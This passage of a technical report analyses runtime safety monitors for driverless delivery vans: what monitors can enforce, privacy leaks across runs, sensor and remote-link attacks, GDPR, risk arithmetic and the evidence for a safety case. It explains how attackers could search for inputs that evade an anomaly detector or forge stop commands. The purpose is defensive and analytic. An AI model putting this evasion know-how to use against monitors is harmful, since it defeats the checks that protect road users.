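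A monitor cannot prove from a finite log that an operator has broken the rule to eventually answer every alarm, because the answer could still come. Adding a limit of 60 seconds makes the rule a safety property, so a monitor can report a violation as soon as it occurs.

Reporting a violation is easier than preventing one. Schneider proved that a monitor that sees only the steps of the current run, and halts the system when it is about to break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. Even some safety properties are beyond such a monitor. For example, it can't prevent an operator from exceeding the 60-second limit, because time keeps passing after the van's software halts. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A cage can block a change of driving mode, but it can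 only observe jamming of the radio link.

Schneider also shows that several such monitors running side by side enforce all their rules. Engineers could therefore add security rules of this kind to a cage without rewriting its safety rules, but they would have to decide what happens when two rules require different reactions.

### A leak that no single log shows

Privacy often depends on what an outsider can infer. Suppose a van waits outside a house and sends encrypted video to its control centre. An eavesdropper can't see the pictures but can measure the amount of data. Compressed video usually takes more data when something in the picture moves. In this invented example, the van waits for the same length of time on two days:

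| Day | Instruction | Someone at the door (secret) | Data sent (visible to the eavesdropper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Wait outside number 12 | No | 2 MB |
| Tuesday | Wait outside number 12 | Yes | 5 MB |

Each log looks faultless on its own, because the van encrypted every picture and sent it only to the control centre. But the van sent 5 MB on Tuesday and a different amount on Monday. An eavesdropper who knows how the amount changes when someone is at the door can use Wednesday's amount to tell whether someone is there. If the van had sent 5 MB on both Monday and Tuesday, the amount would have revealed nothing.

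A rule against this leak has to compare runs. For every two runs t and t′, it requires that

public inputs of t = public inputs of t′ ⇒ visible outputs of t = visible outputs of t′.

Clarkson and Schneider call rules of this kind hyperproperties. An ordinary property can be checked on each trace separately, while a hyperproperty applies to the whole set of traces a system can produce. Here the bad thing is a pair of traces, but it can involve more. In one of their examples, a secret is split into k shares, and the system's runs together must not output all k. Similarly, one street recording of a resident leaving home reveals little, but recordings from ten mornings may reveal a routine.

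Hyperproperties also complicate the aim of keeping a system within its tested behaviour. Forbidding some of a system's behaviour can never break a safety property, but it can expose a secret. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without any fixed pattern. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If engineers remove the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. A van could hide activity at the door by sending random amounts of filler data, and a cage that suppressed the filler as untested behaviour would expose that activity again.

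### What it costs to compare runs

A monitor for such a rule has to keep information about earlier runs. The simplest version stores them all and compares each new run with every stored one, so n runs require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. A fleet of 100 vans making ten trips a day would produce 30,000 runs in a month, which would require about 450 million comparisons.

*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) presents ways to reduce this work. The monitor discards a stored run if another one places stricter requirements on future runs. When several runs begin identically, it can store and check the shared part once. In a test with 1,000 runs of a small circuit, the first version of the tool created 499,500 monitor instances, one for each pair, and took about 17 seconds. The second version needed 127 instances and 1.6 seconds. The savings vary. For 1,142 runs of a counter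 circuit, the second version still created 22,341 instances.

Circuits are easier to check because engineers can give them exactly the same inputs twice, which is impossible on a street. If the van sends more data on one day than on another, the cause may be a person at the door or a tree moving in the wind. The monitor would need an abstraction that filters out irrelevant differences, which, as in the situation monitor, could also remove something important. A monitor that limits how often the fleet records the same household must keep a list of addresses and dates, which is itself sensitive.

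*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) calls a property non-monitorable if no finite observation can lead to a conclusive verdict. An example would be a rule that every run of the van with someone at the door must look, from outside, like some possible run with nobody there. The monitor can't report a violation when it hasn't yet seen a matching run, because one may appear later, and finding a match doesn't prove compliance, because a later run with someone at the door may have none.

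*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) proposes that the monitor construct the missing runs instead of waiting for them. A generator produces possible runs that start without a secret, and the monitor reports a violation if none of them matches the observed run. The verdict is reliable only if the generator covers every such run the system could produce. For a van, the generator would probably be a simulator. If the simulator left out windy days, the monitor would raise false alarms. If it produced runs that the real van never could, the monitor might accept an impossible match and miss a leak.

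Checking for leaks before release may be more practical. Clarkson and Schneider show that engineers can turn a rule about pairs of runs into an ordinary safety property by examining two copies of the system together. They give both copies the same public inputs but different secrets, then check for any visible difference. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* extends this method to a larger class of rules and to high-level designs of industrial systems. The Clausthal group could try it on mode control, which is already a state machine. For the video leak, engineers could run the software twice on the same recorded scene, once with the person edited out, and compare the amounts of data. This removes the problem of the moving tree, although the result applies only to the replayed scenes.

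### Manipulated sensor data

The two existing monitors could help against some attacks on the sensors. The function monitor that stopped the car in front of the box in 2026 would have detected the same disagreement between camera and LiDAR if an attacker had put the picture there. TU Graz is developing a defence on a similar principle for lane-keeping systems. It combines data from several sensors to detect anomalies and trains the software to resist attacks.

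Comparing sensors is less useful if the attacker can deceive all of them, or if the attacker only wants the vehicle to stop, because a correct alarm will stop it. The group's plans for driving on safely after a fault also matter for security, because a van that can slow down and continue is harder to immobilise than one that brakes whenever its sensors disagree.

Novelty detection has a more basic weakness against attackers. Its error rate describes how often it misses unfamiliar images from some collection. An attacker can instead search for an image that is dangerous and still has a rebuilding error below the threshold, much as Bouman and Heskes searched for meaningless ones. Suppose a detector flags 99% of manipulated images. If an attacker can try N independent variants on a copy of the detector, the chance of finding at least one that gets through is

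1 − 0.99ᴺ.

If a detector misses 1% of anomalies and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it, and one who tries 300 has a 95% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer. An attack on a real street is harder than this calculation suggests, because the manipulation has to work at changing distances and in changing light, and other sensors may contradict it. Still, engineers can't use a miss rate measured on accidental anomalies to estimate resistance to attack. They need tests in which somebody who knows the detector tries to defeat it.

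Attackers could also exploit the development cycle by staging scenes for the cage to record and so influence what the retrained version treats as normal. The engineers' labels and acceptance tests are the main protection. They would work better if engineers also checked whether many similar recordings came from one place.

An attacker who has broken into the vehicle's computers can alter the data that the monitors receive without touching the sensors. Schneider's two conditions for a trustworthy monitor are that it receives correct and complete input and that the monitored system cannot change the monitor's state. A cage that takes its object lists from compromised perception software fails the first condition. Running the monitors on the same processor as the driving software saves hardware, but without strict separation it could violate the second. In *FIVADMI*, Mahbub, Nehme and colleagues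 propose an in-vehicle anomaly detection framework that combines monitoring with isolation.

### The remote link as a target

The control centre makes the cage more capable but also more attractive to attackers. Anyone who could impersonate the operator could switch the cage off, removing the main protection against collisions. A van accepts a control centre's mode changes only after that centre has taken over the control rights. Aniculaesei and colleagues (2023) describe this handover and who may request each mode, but not how the van verifies that a request is genuine. That omission is understandable for a prototype on a test track, but a van on public roads would need authentication, encryption and a record of every command.

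The remote link would be a good place to start with a security cage, because the necessary rules are safety properties and the cage controls the action in question. A monitor could require that

change of mode at the centre's request ⇒ valid signature from the centre that holds the control rights.

This rule doesn't protect against a dishonest operator or a thief with the operator's password, since both can send correctly signed requests. For the most dangerous commands, such as switching off the cage while the van is moving, the van could require confirmation from a second person or reject the command. Perspicuous Computing's *C3* combines runtime monitoring with confidential computing, which shields programs and data from the rest of the computer while a processor is using them. The project is partly a response to legal requirements for remote human oversight of autonomous driving.

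Vehicle makers in Europe must already address such risks to get their vehicles approved. In 2020, Schmittner, Dobaj and colleagues, in *A Preliminary View on Automotive Cyber Security Management Systems*, described upcoming rules that would require a cybersecurity management system covering a vehicle's whole life and a security argument for each vehicle type. UN Regulation No. 155 now contains these requirements, and the EU has applied it to all new cars and vans since July 2024. It also requires manufacturers to detect and respond to attacks on vehicles in use. A cage could supply some of the data for this, but the manufacturer would have to include the cage and the control centre in its security argument.

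### Street recordings and data protection

A cage collects personal data in two ways. It sends live pictures to the control centre, and it records the surroundings whenever a monitor raises an alarm. With the sensors in the group's SafeWahr project, storing the data from the last 100 metres before each alarm would take about 3.3 gigabytes.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers recordings from which someone could reasonably identify a person. A company that makes such recordings must have a legal basis, collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose, and delete or anonymize personal data once that purpose no longer requires them. Relying on consent is hardly practical when the people recorded are passers-by. Before a company starts systematically monitoring public places on a large scale, it must also assess the risks to the people concerned.

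Recording only around alarms fits these rules much better than recording everything, but it also makes the recordings more likely to show people doing something unusual. The 2026 trial recorded a person lying on the ground. In real traffic, a recording like that might show someone who has collapsed, and the GDPR protects health information especially strictly. False alarms add recordings that serve no safety purpose, so a monitor's false-alarm rate affects privacy as well as traffic.

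Engineers can reduce the data in several ways. The van could keep only data from the sensors relevant to the alarm, or send the operator LiDAR points by default and video only when needed. In limited mode the operator has to watch continuously, so video is easier to justify then than during normal driving. Each reduction can remove information that engineers later need to explain an alarm. For example, if a leaf covers the front camera, images from the side cameras might show where it came from.

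Blurring faces and number plates protects people but may not make them anonymous, because clothing, place and time can still identify them. A perception network trained on many pedestrians with blurred heads could also come to rely on the blur, and a situation monitor trained on the same images could flag sharp faces as unfamiliar. How serious this is depends on the task. Posture matters more than the face for recognising a person on the ground, but software that predicts whether a pedestrian has noticed the van may need to see where the person is looking. Engineers should therefore keep some unaltered images, under strict access rules, for testing retrained networks.

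Engineers may also be able to delete a recording after reproducing the alarm in simulation, as Mauritz's procedure does. They would first rebuild the scene with an artificial pedestrian and confirm that the simulation triggers the same fault. Once the recording is gone, they cannot correct a mistake in the reconstruction, so the company has to decide how long to allow for checking and then delete the recording.

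### When a stop command fails its security check

Safety and security can require opposite reactions to the same event. For example, a van may receive an order to stop that appears to come from its control centre but has an invalid digital signature. The certificate may have expired, or someone may have forged the order.

| Rule for the van | If the order is genuine | If the order is forged |
|---|---|---|
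| Ignore the order | The van may drive into a danger that only the operator has noticed | No harm |
| Brake immediately | The van stops as intended | Anyone with a suitable transmitter could stop vans abruptly in traffic |
| Slow down, pull over where there is room, and request a new signed order | The van stops later than intended | An attacker can delay the van but can't make it brake abruptly |

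Safety engineers who considered only accidents might choose immediate braking, while security engineers who considered only attacks might choose to ignore the order. Let q be the probability that an order with an invalid signature is genuine, H the harm from ignoring a genuine order, and B the harm from braking for a forged one. Braking immediately is better than ignoring the order if

q · H > (1 − q) · B.

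In a trial without attackers, q is close to 1, which favours braking. But if people learned that vans obey unsigned orders, they would have a reason to forge them, and q would fall. Engineers therefore can't estimate q from last year's logs, the way they might estimate a brake's failure rate.

A joint hazard and threat analysis addresses this by considering both columns of the table together. Under ISO 26262, a hazard analysis rates how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and whether the people involved could avoid the harm. A threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 rates the damage from an attack and how feasible the attack is. The two can share a list of possible harms, but engineers shouldn't carry the frequency rating over to the threat analysis, because an attacker can wait for the worst moment.

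Such an analysis would probably favour pulling over on most city streets, since the consequences are tolerable whether the order is genuine or forged. The cage's obstacle detection stays active and can still brake for anything in the safe zone. An order to end an emergency stop needs a stricter rule, because a forged one could set the van moving towards somebody. The van should reject it without a valid signature, even if this leaves the van blocking a lane until someone on site can drive it away. To investigate the failed order, engineers need the message, the certificate and the time, but usually no pictures of the street.

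## How much assurance a cage adds

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A delivery company that fits its vans with a cage would like its safety case to state how much safer the cage makes them. The safety gain depends on how many dangerous situations the cage misses, how many needless alarms it raises and how much harm its reactions cause.

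*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three similar measures. Safety gain is the improvement in safety from a monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the loss of performance. Safety gain can be negative, because a monitor can make a system more dangerous. Simpler versions of it that only count correct and incorrect alarms can't be negative.

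### Adding up the risk

Suppose the driving system has h dangerous failures per hour, each of which would lead to an accident. The cage detects a share d of them, and its reaction prevents the accident in a share s of the detected cases. The cage also raises f needless alarms per hour, and each needless reaction causes an accident with probability r. If c₁ is the harm from an accident the cage fails to prevent and c₂ the harm from one it causes, then

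risk per hour = h · (1 − d·s) · c₁ + f · r · c₂.

The following figures are invented. The driving system has 100 dangerous failures per million hours, d and s are both 90%, r is 1 in 10,000, and both kinds of accident are equally harmful. The table gives accidents per million hours.

| Needless alarms | Accidents not prevented | Accidents caused by the cage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cage | 100 | 0 | 100 |
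| One every 10 hours | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| One every hour | 19 | 100 | 119 |
| One every 2 minutes | 19 | 3,000 | 3,019 |

The cage detects the same share of failures in the last three rows, but it prevents most accidents in one and increases them thirtyfold in another. The assumption of equal harm is probably too pessimistic. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) notes that a needless stop is likely to do less harm than hitting a pedestrian. If an accident caused by the cage did only a tenth of the harm, one needless alarm per hour would be acceptable in this example.

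The probability r also varies with the situation. It is tiny for a van at walking pace in a yard and much higher on a motorway. Needless alarms tend to come when something unusual is happening, which may be the worst time for an abrupt reaction. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly on 12 May 1997. As designed, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset of the electronics. But the roll was real, and the reset blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

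### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Suppose a cage checks the situation once a second and something dangerous is happening in one second out of 100,000, or about once in 28 hours. Its detector flags 99% of dangerous seconds and 1% of harmless ones. In 10 million seconds, it flags 99 of the 100 dangerous seconds but also 99,999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct.

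In general, if p is the share of dangerous moments, d the share of them that the detector flags and α the share of harmless moments that it flags, the probability that an alarm is correct is

d·p / (d·p + α·(1 − p)).

Raising d from 99% to 100% would make almost no difference here. Half of the alarms would be correct only if α fell to about 1 in 100,000.

This problem is hard to see in most published tests because they contain far more danger than ordinary traffic. In *EvoEye*, 79% of a learned monitor's alarms at a simulated intersection were correct when it was set to flag about 1% of safe frames. But more than half of the test scenarios ended in a collision, and 8.7% of the frames were unsafe. If only one frame in 100,000 were unsafe, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about one alarm in 1,800 correct. *Drive the Thoughts* tested monitors on 100 driving plans, nine of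 which were unsafe. One group of monitors flagged five or six of the unsafe plans and 28 to 44 of the safe ones, so fewer than a fifth of each monitor's alarms were correct, even though unsafe plans were common.

A cage can be worthwhile even if most of its alarms are false, though its usual reaction has to be milder when the danger is rarer. Preventing one collision may justify a thousand brief reductions in speed, but it does not justify a thousand emergency stops on a motorway.

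### Why failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

The driving system's failure rate and the monitor's miss rate can be multiplied only if the monitor is no more likely to miss a failure in the situations where the driving system tends to fail. In that case, a driving system that fails in one situation in 1,000 and a monitor that misses one failure in 100 would together leave one undetected failure in 100,000 situations. But snow, darkness and unusual objects can make a situation hard for both.

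Here is an invented example with a million situations, a tenth of them hard:

| | Hard | Ordinary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures of the driving system | 1,000 | 90 | 1,090 |
| Chance that the monitor would miss a failure | 50% | 1% | 5.9% |
| Undetected failures | 500 | about 1 | about 501 |

Multiplying the overall figures, 1,090 failures by 5.9%, gives 64 undetected failures. The real number is almost eight times as high. Littlewood and Rushby quote the general formula for two such components, A and B:

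P(both fail) = P(A fails) · P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ_A and θ_B are their failure probabilities in each situation. The covariance is positive if the two tend to find the same situations hard. Engineers can estimate the first two probabilities by testing each component separately, but they rarely know the covariance. The monitor in the example is still useful, because it catches more than half of the failures. It is just much less useful than its average suggests.

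Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found this kind of dependence in practice. They trained small networks to predict, from a driving planner's internal data, whether its planned path would bring the car too close to another road user. Depending on the planner, 10.6% to 20.7% of these predicted collisions involved an object the planner had not detected. With the threshold set to flag 10% of harmless plans, the version that used only the planner's internal data caught a smaller share of the collisions with undetected objects than of the others, for all four planners tested.

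The dependence can also change when developers retrain the driving system. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2022) found in simulated driving that improving the controller could make a separate safety monitor less effective. Some training made the controller safer but the vehicle less safe. For example, suppose a controller has 100 dangerous failures and the monitor catches 90, leaving 10 accidents. After retraining, the controller has only 50 failures, but they are subtler and the monitor catches 30, leaving 20 accidents. So the safety case for the new version can't use a detection rate measured before retraining.

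### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is valid. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might be fault-free. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", meaning it may contain no fault that could ever cause a critical failure.

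Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails when the plant needs it, and p_B the probability that the simple system is imperfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A · p_B.

Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect simple system always fails when the complex one does. Whether the simple system is imperfect depends only on its design, which doesn't change from one situation to the next. Knowing this therefore doesn't help predict whether the complex system will fail in a given situation, so the probability that the complex system fails can be multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

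This argument requires "perfection" to rule out failure in every situation. Even a valid proof that the software meets its specification doesn't establish this, because the specification may be wrong. Perfection must also be a property of the whole design, not of its performance in a particular situation, and p_B must describe a chance in the world, like a particular coin's chance of landing heads.

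In practice, assessors don't know p_A and p_B, and a doubt about shared requirements or sensors affects their estimates of both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes common to both systems:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates if there is no common cause. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from common causes. Reducing P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ each would still leave the total slightly above 10⁻⁵, because it can never fall below C.

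For a monitor that watches a continuously operating system, which is closer to a cage, the corresponding bound is

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F · P_B,

where M is the rate of failures due to shared mechanisms such as sensors and F is the rate of all the system's other failures. Suppose the driving system has 100 dangerous failures per million hours, five of them caused by a LiDAR sensor that it shares with the monitor. If the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 5 + 95 · 0.01, or about six.

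This result does not lower the bound for a learned monitor. Once the monitor has missed a single dangerous failure in testing, engineers know it is imperfect, so P_B is 1 and the bound is 100, the same as without a monitor. A learned monitor may still prevent many accidents, but its developers have to measure how often it catches the failures of the particular system it monitors. The result is more likely to help with a small rule-based monitor, because engineers can specify it completely and verify it formally.

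Only part of the Clausthal cage is a good candidate. The rule that the van must stop when an object is in the safe zone is simple enough to verify, and so is the state machine that carries out the stop. The LiDAR filtering that feeds the rule is not simple enough to verify, since the group has acknowledged that the filtering sometimes failed to distinguish the ground from other objects. Filtering errors would have to be counted in M, which could then be the largest term.

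Even a perfect monitor is only as good as the property it checks. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking that property from the safety case rather than from the detailed software requirements, because the requirements are often wrong. On this view, "no obstacle within stopping distance" is a better property to check than many of the lane-change assistant's rules.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about perception. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested a method with a mathematical safety guarantee in 54 simulated driving scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With learned perception, 45 were unsafe, and the method made 33 of those safe. In the other 12, the perception errors were outside the limits on which the guarantee depends.

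### What the cage trials can support

The group's published trials show that its monitors can detect certain problems and stop a vehicle, but not how reliably. The trials used a few staged scenarios, with vehicles that were stationary or moving slowly, and the group tuned the van's monitor on the same test track. None of them produced a rate of missed dangers or needless stops over long drives. The longest test on real traffic data was Mauritz's analysis of about 12 minutes of motorway recordings, in which the monitor couldn't influence the car.

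Aslam and colleagues mention "extensive vehicle testing" in their 2026 abstract but report only the two qualitative car-park trials. No later paper from the group appears to provide quantitative results.

The formula for failure-free test miles also shows how little a few successful trials can prove. With 95% confidence, one success shows only that the detection rate is at least 5%, and ten in a row show that it is at least 74%. Showing a rate of at least 99% takes 299 successes in a row. These figures hold only if the trials are a random sample of the dangers on the road, and the group chose its scenarios itself. That is normal for a feasibility study, but such trials can't support a claim in a safety case that the cage prevents a particular share of accidents.

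### The best recent measurements

Other researchers have measured both detections and false alarms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD, another compared image properties such as brightness with the training data, and the third examined the network's internal features. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor that tracks objects over time and raises an alarm if, for instance, a nearby pedestrian suddenly disappears from the perception output. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) looked for anomalies in data from a vehicle fleet.

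| Source | Test | Dangers or anomalies found | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Recorded driving, four planners | 34–54% of collision episodes | One every 2 minutes |
| Xiong and colleagues | The same recordings, lower threshold | 71–84% of collision episodes | One every 30 seconds |
| *EvoEye* | Simulated motorway | 17.6% of unsafe frames | About 1% of safe frames |
| *EvoEye* | Simulated intersection | 54.3% of unsafe frames | About 1% of safe frames |
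| Dario and colleagues | 2,212 synthetic runway images | 48% of images with errors | 39% of images without errors |
| *Taming Silent Failures* | Perception failures and normal scenarios | 29 of 31 failures | None in 100 normal scenarios |
| *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* | Vehicle fleet data | 23.4% of anomalies | 1% of normal data |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because they measure different events. Still, most of these monitors miss many dangers unless they raise far more needless alarms than would be practical for a driverless van. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. Their results also show that a low miss rate means little by itself. When they added mild noise to the images, the monitor that compared image properties missed no errors, but it rejected 99.8% of all images.

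The result in *Taming Silent Failures* is the most encouraging. However, with no false alarms in 100 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per scenario, at 95% confidence. If each scenario lasted a minute, that would be about two false alarms an hour, too many for the invented van.

Xiong and colleagues provide the most useful test for a cage because they counted separate alarms over time and also tested a reaction. In simulated emergencies, automatic braking reduced one planner's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. The rate fell from 36.6% to 0.6% for stationary obstacles, but only from 85.2% to 55.6% in head-on encounters, where a stopped car is still in the oncoming vehicle's path. Since every scenario was an emergency, the test couldn't measure how much harm needless braking would do in ordinary traffic.

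Simple rules missed most unsafe frames in the *EvoEye* tests. At the same 1% false-alarm setting, a monitor based on safe-distance rules detected 10.8% of unsafe frames on the motorway and 10.3% at the intersection. A rule based on the time left before a collision detected none on the motorway and 1.6% at the intersection. Both rules used positions from the driving system's own perception, so they may have inherited its errors. The monitors that are easiest to verify may therefore miss the most unsafe frames, at least if they depend on the same perception as the driving system.

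False alarms would be fairly quick to measure. Xiong and colleagues had only 50 minutes of recordings for their evaluation, too little to test for a rate of one false alarm per hour. About 30 hours of driving without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that a cage raises at most one every 10 hours. One van could complete those hours in a week, but it would need to drive its intended routes at its normal speeds. Measuring missed dangers takes far longer because real dangers are rare, so developers will have to rely partly on simulation and staged tests.

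### What standards ask of a monitor

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, allows engineers to protect a learned component with a separate monitor. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), they must make the two sufficiently independent, analyse failures that could affect both or spread from one to the other, and remove their causes. They can then treat the learned component as not safety-related, but they must develop the monitor to the level of rigour originally assigned to that component.

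It would be difficult to rely on the 2026 cage in a safety case, because its function monitor compares the outputs of learned perception models and its situation monitor uses a neural network. Developers would have to assure the learned components in the cage instead of those in the perception system. The monitors also share sensors, and some requirements and training data, with the system they check, which weakens the claim that they are independent of it. Aslam and colleagues note that the car industry has no standard procedure for arguing that learned perception is safe.

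*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists "defeaters", or reasons why an argument that relies on monitors might fail. A monitor that intervenes too readily can make the wider system unsafe. A monitor can also become outdated as sensors degrade or the environment changes. The designers may have overlooked interactions between safety and security, or not planned for a person to take over when a monitor fails. The suggested remedies include analysing and simulating the whole system early in its design. For a delivery van, the whole system would include the traffic behind it and the operator's workload.

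With the evidence published so far, a company could make only narrow claims about the cage, for instance that the van stopped for a static obstacle at up to 20 km/h on a test track. It would have to show that the driving system was safe enough without counting on the cage to prevent accidents. The cage could still be worth fitting because, as Littlewood and Rushby point out, a monitor protects against the possibility that the safety case is wrong. But the company would have to account for the accidents that needless stops might cause.
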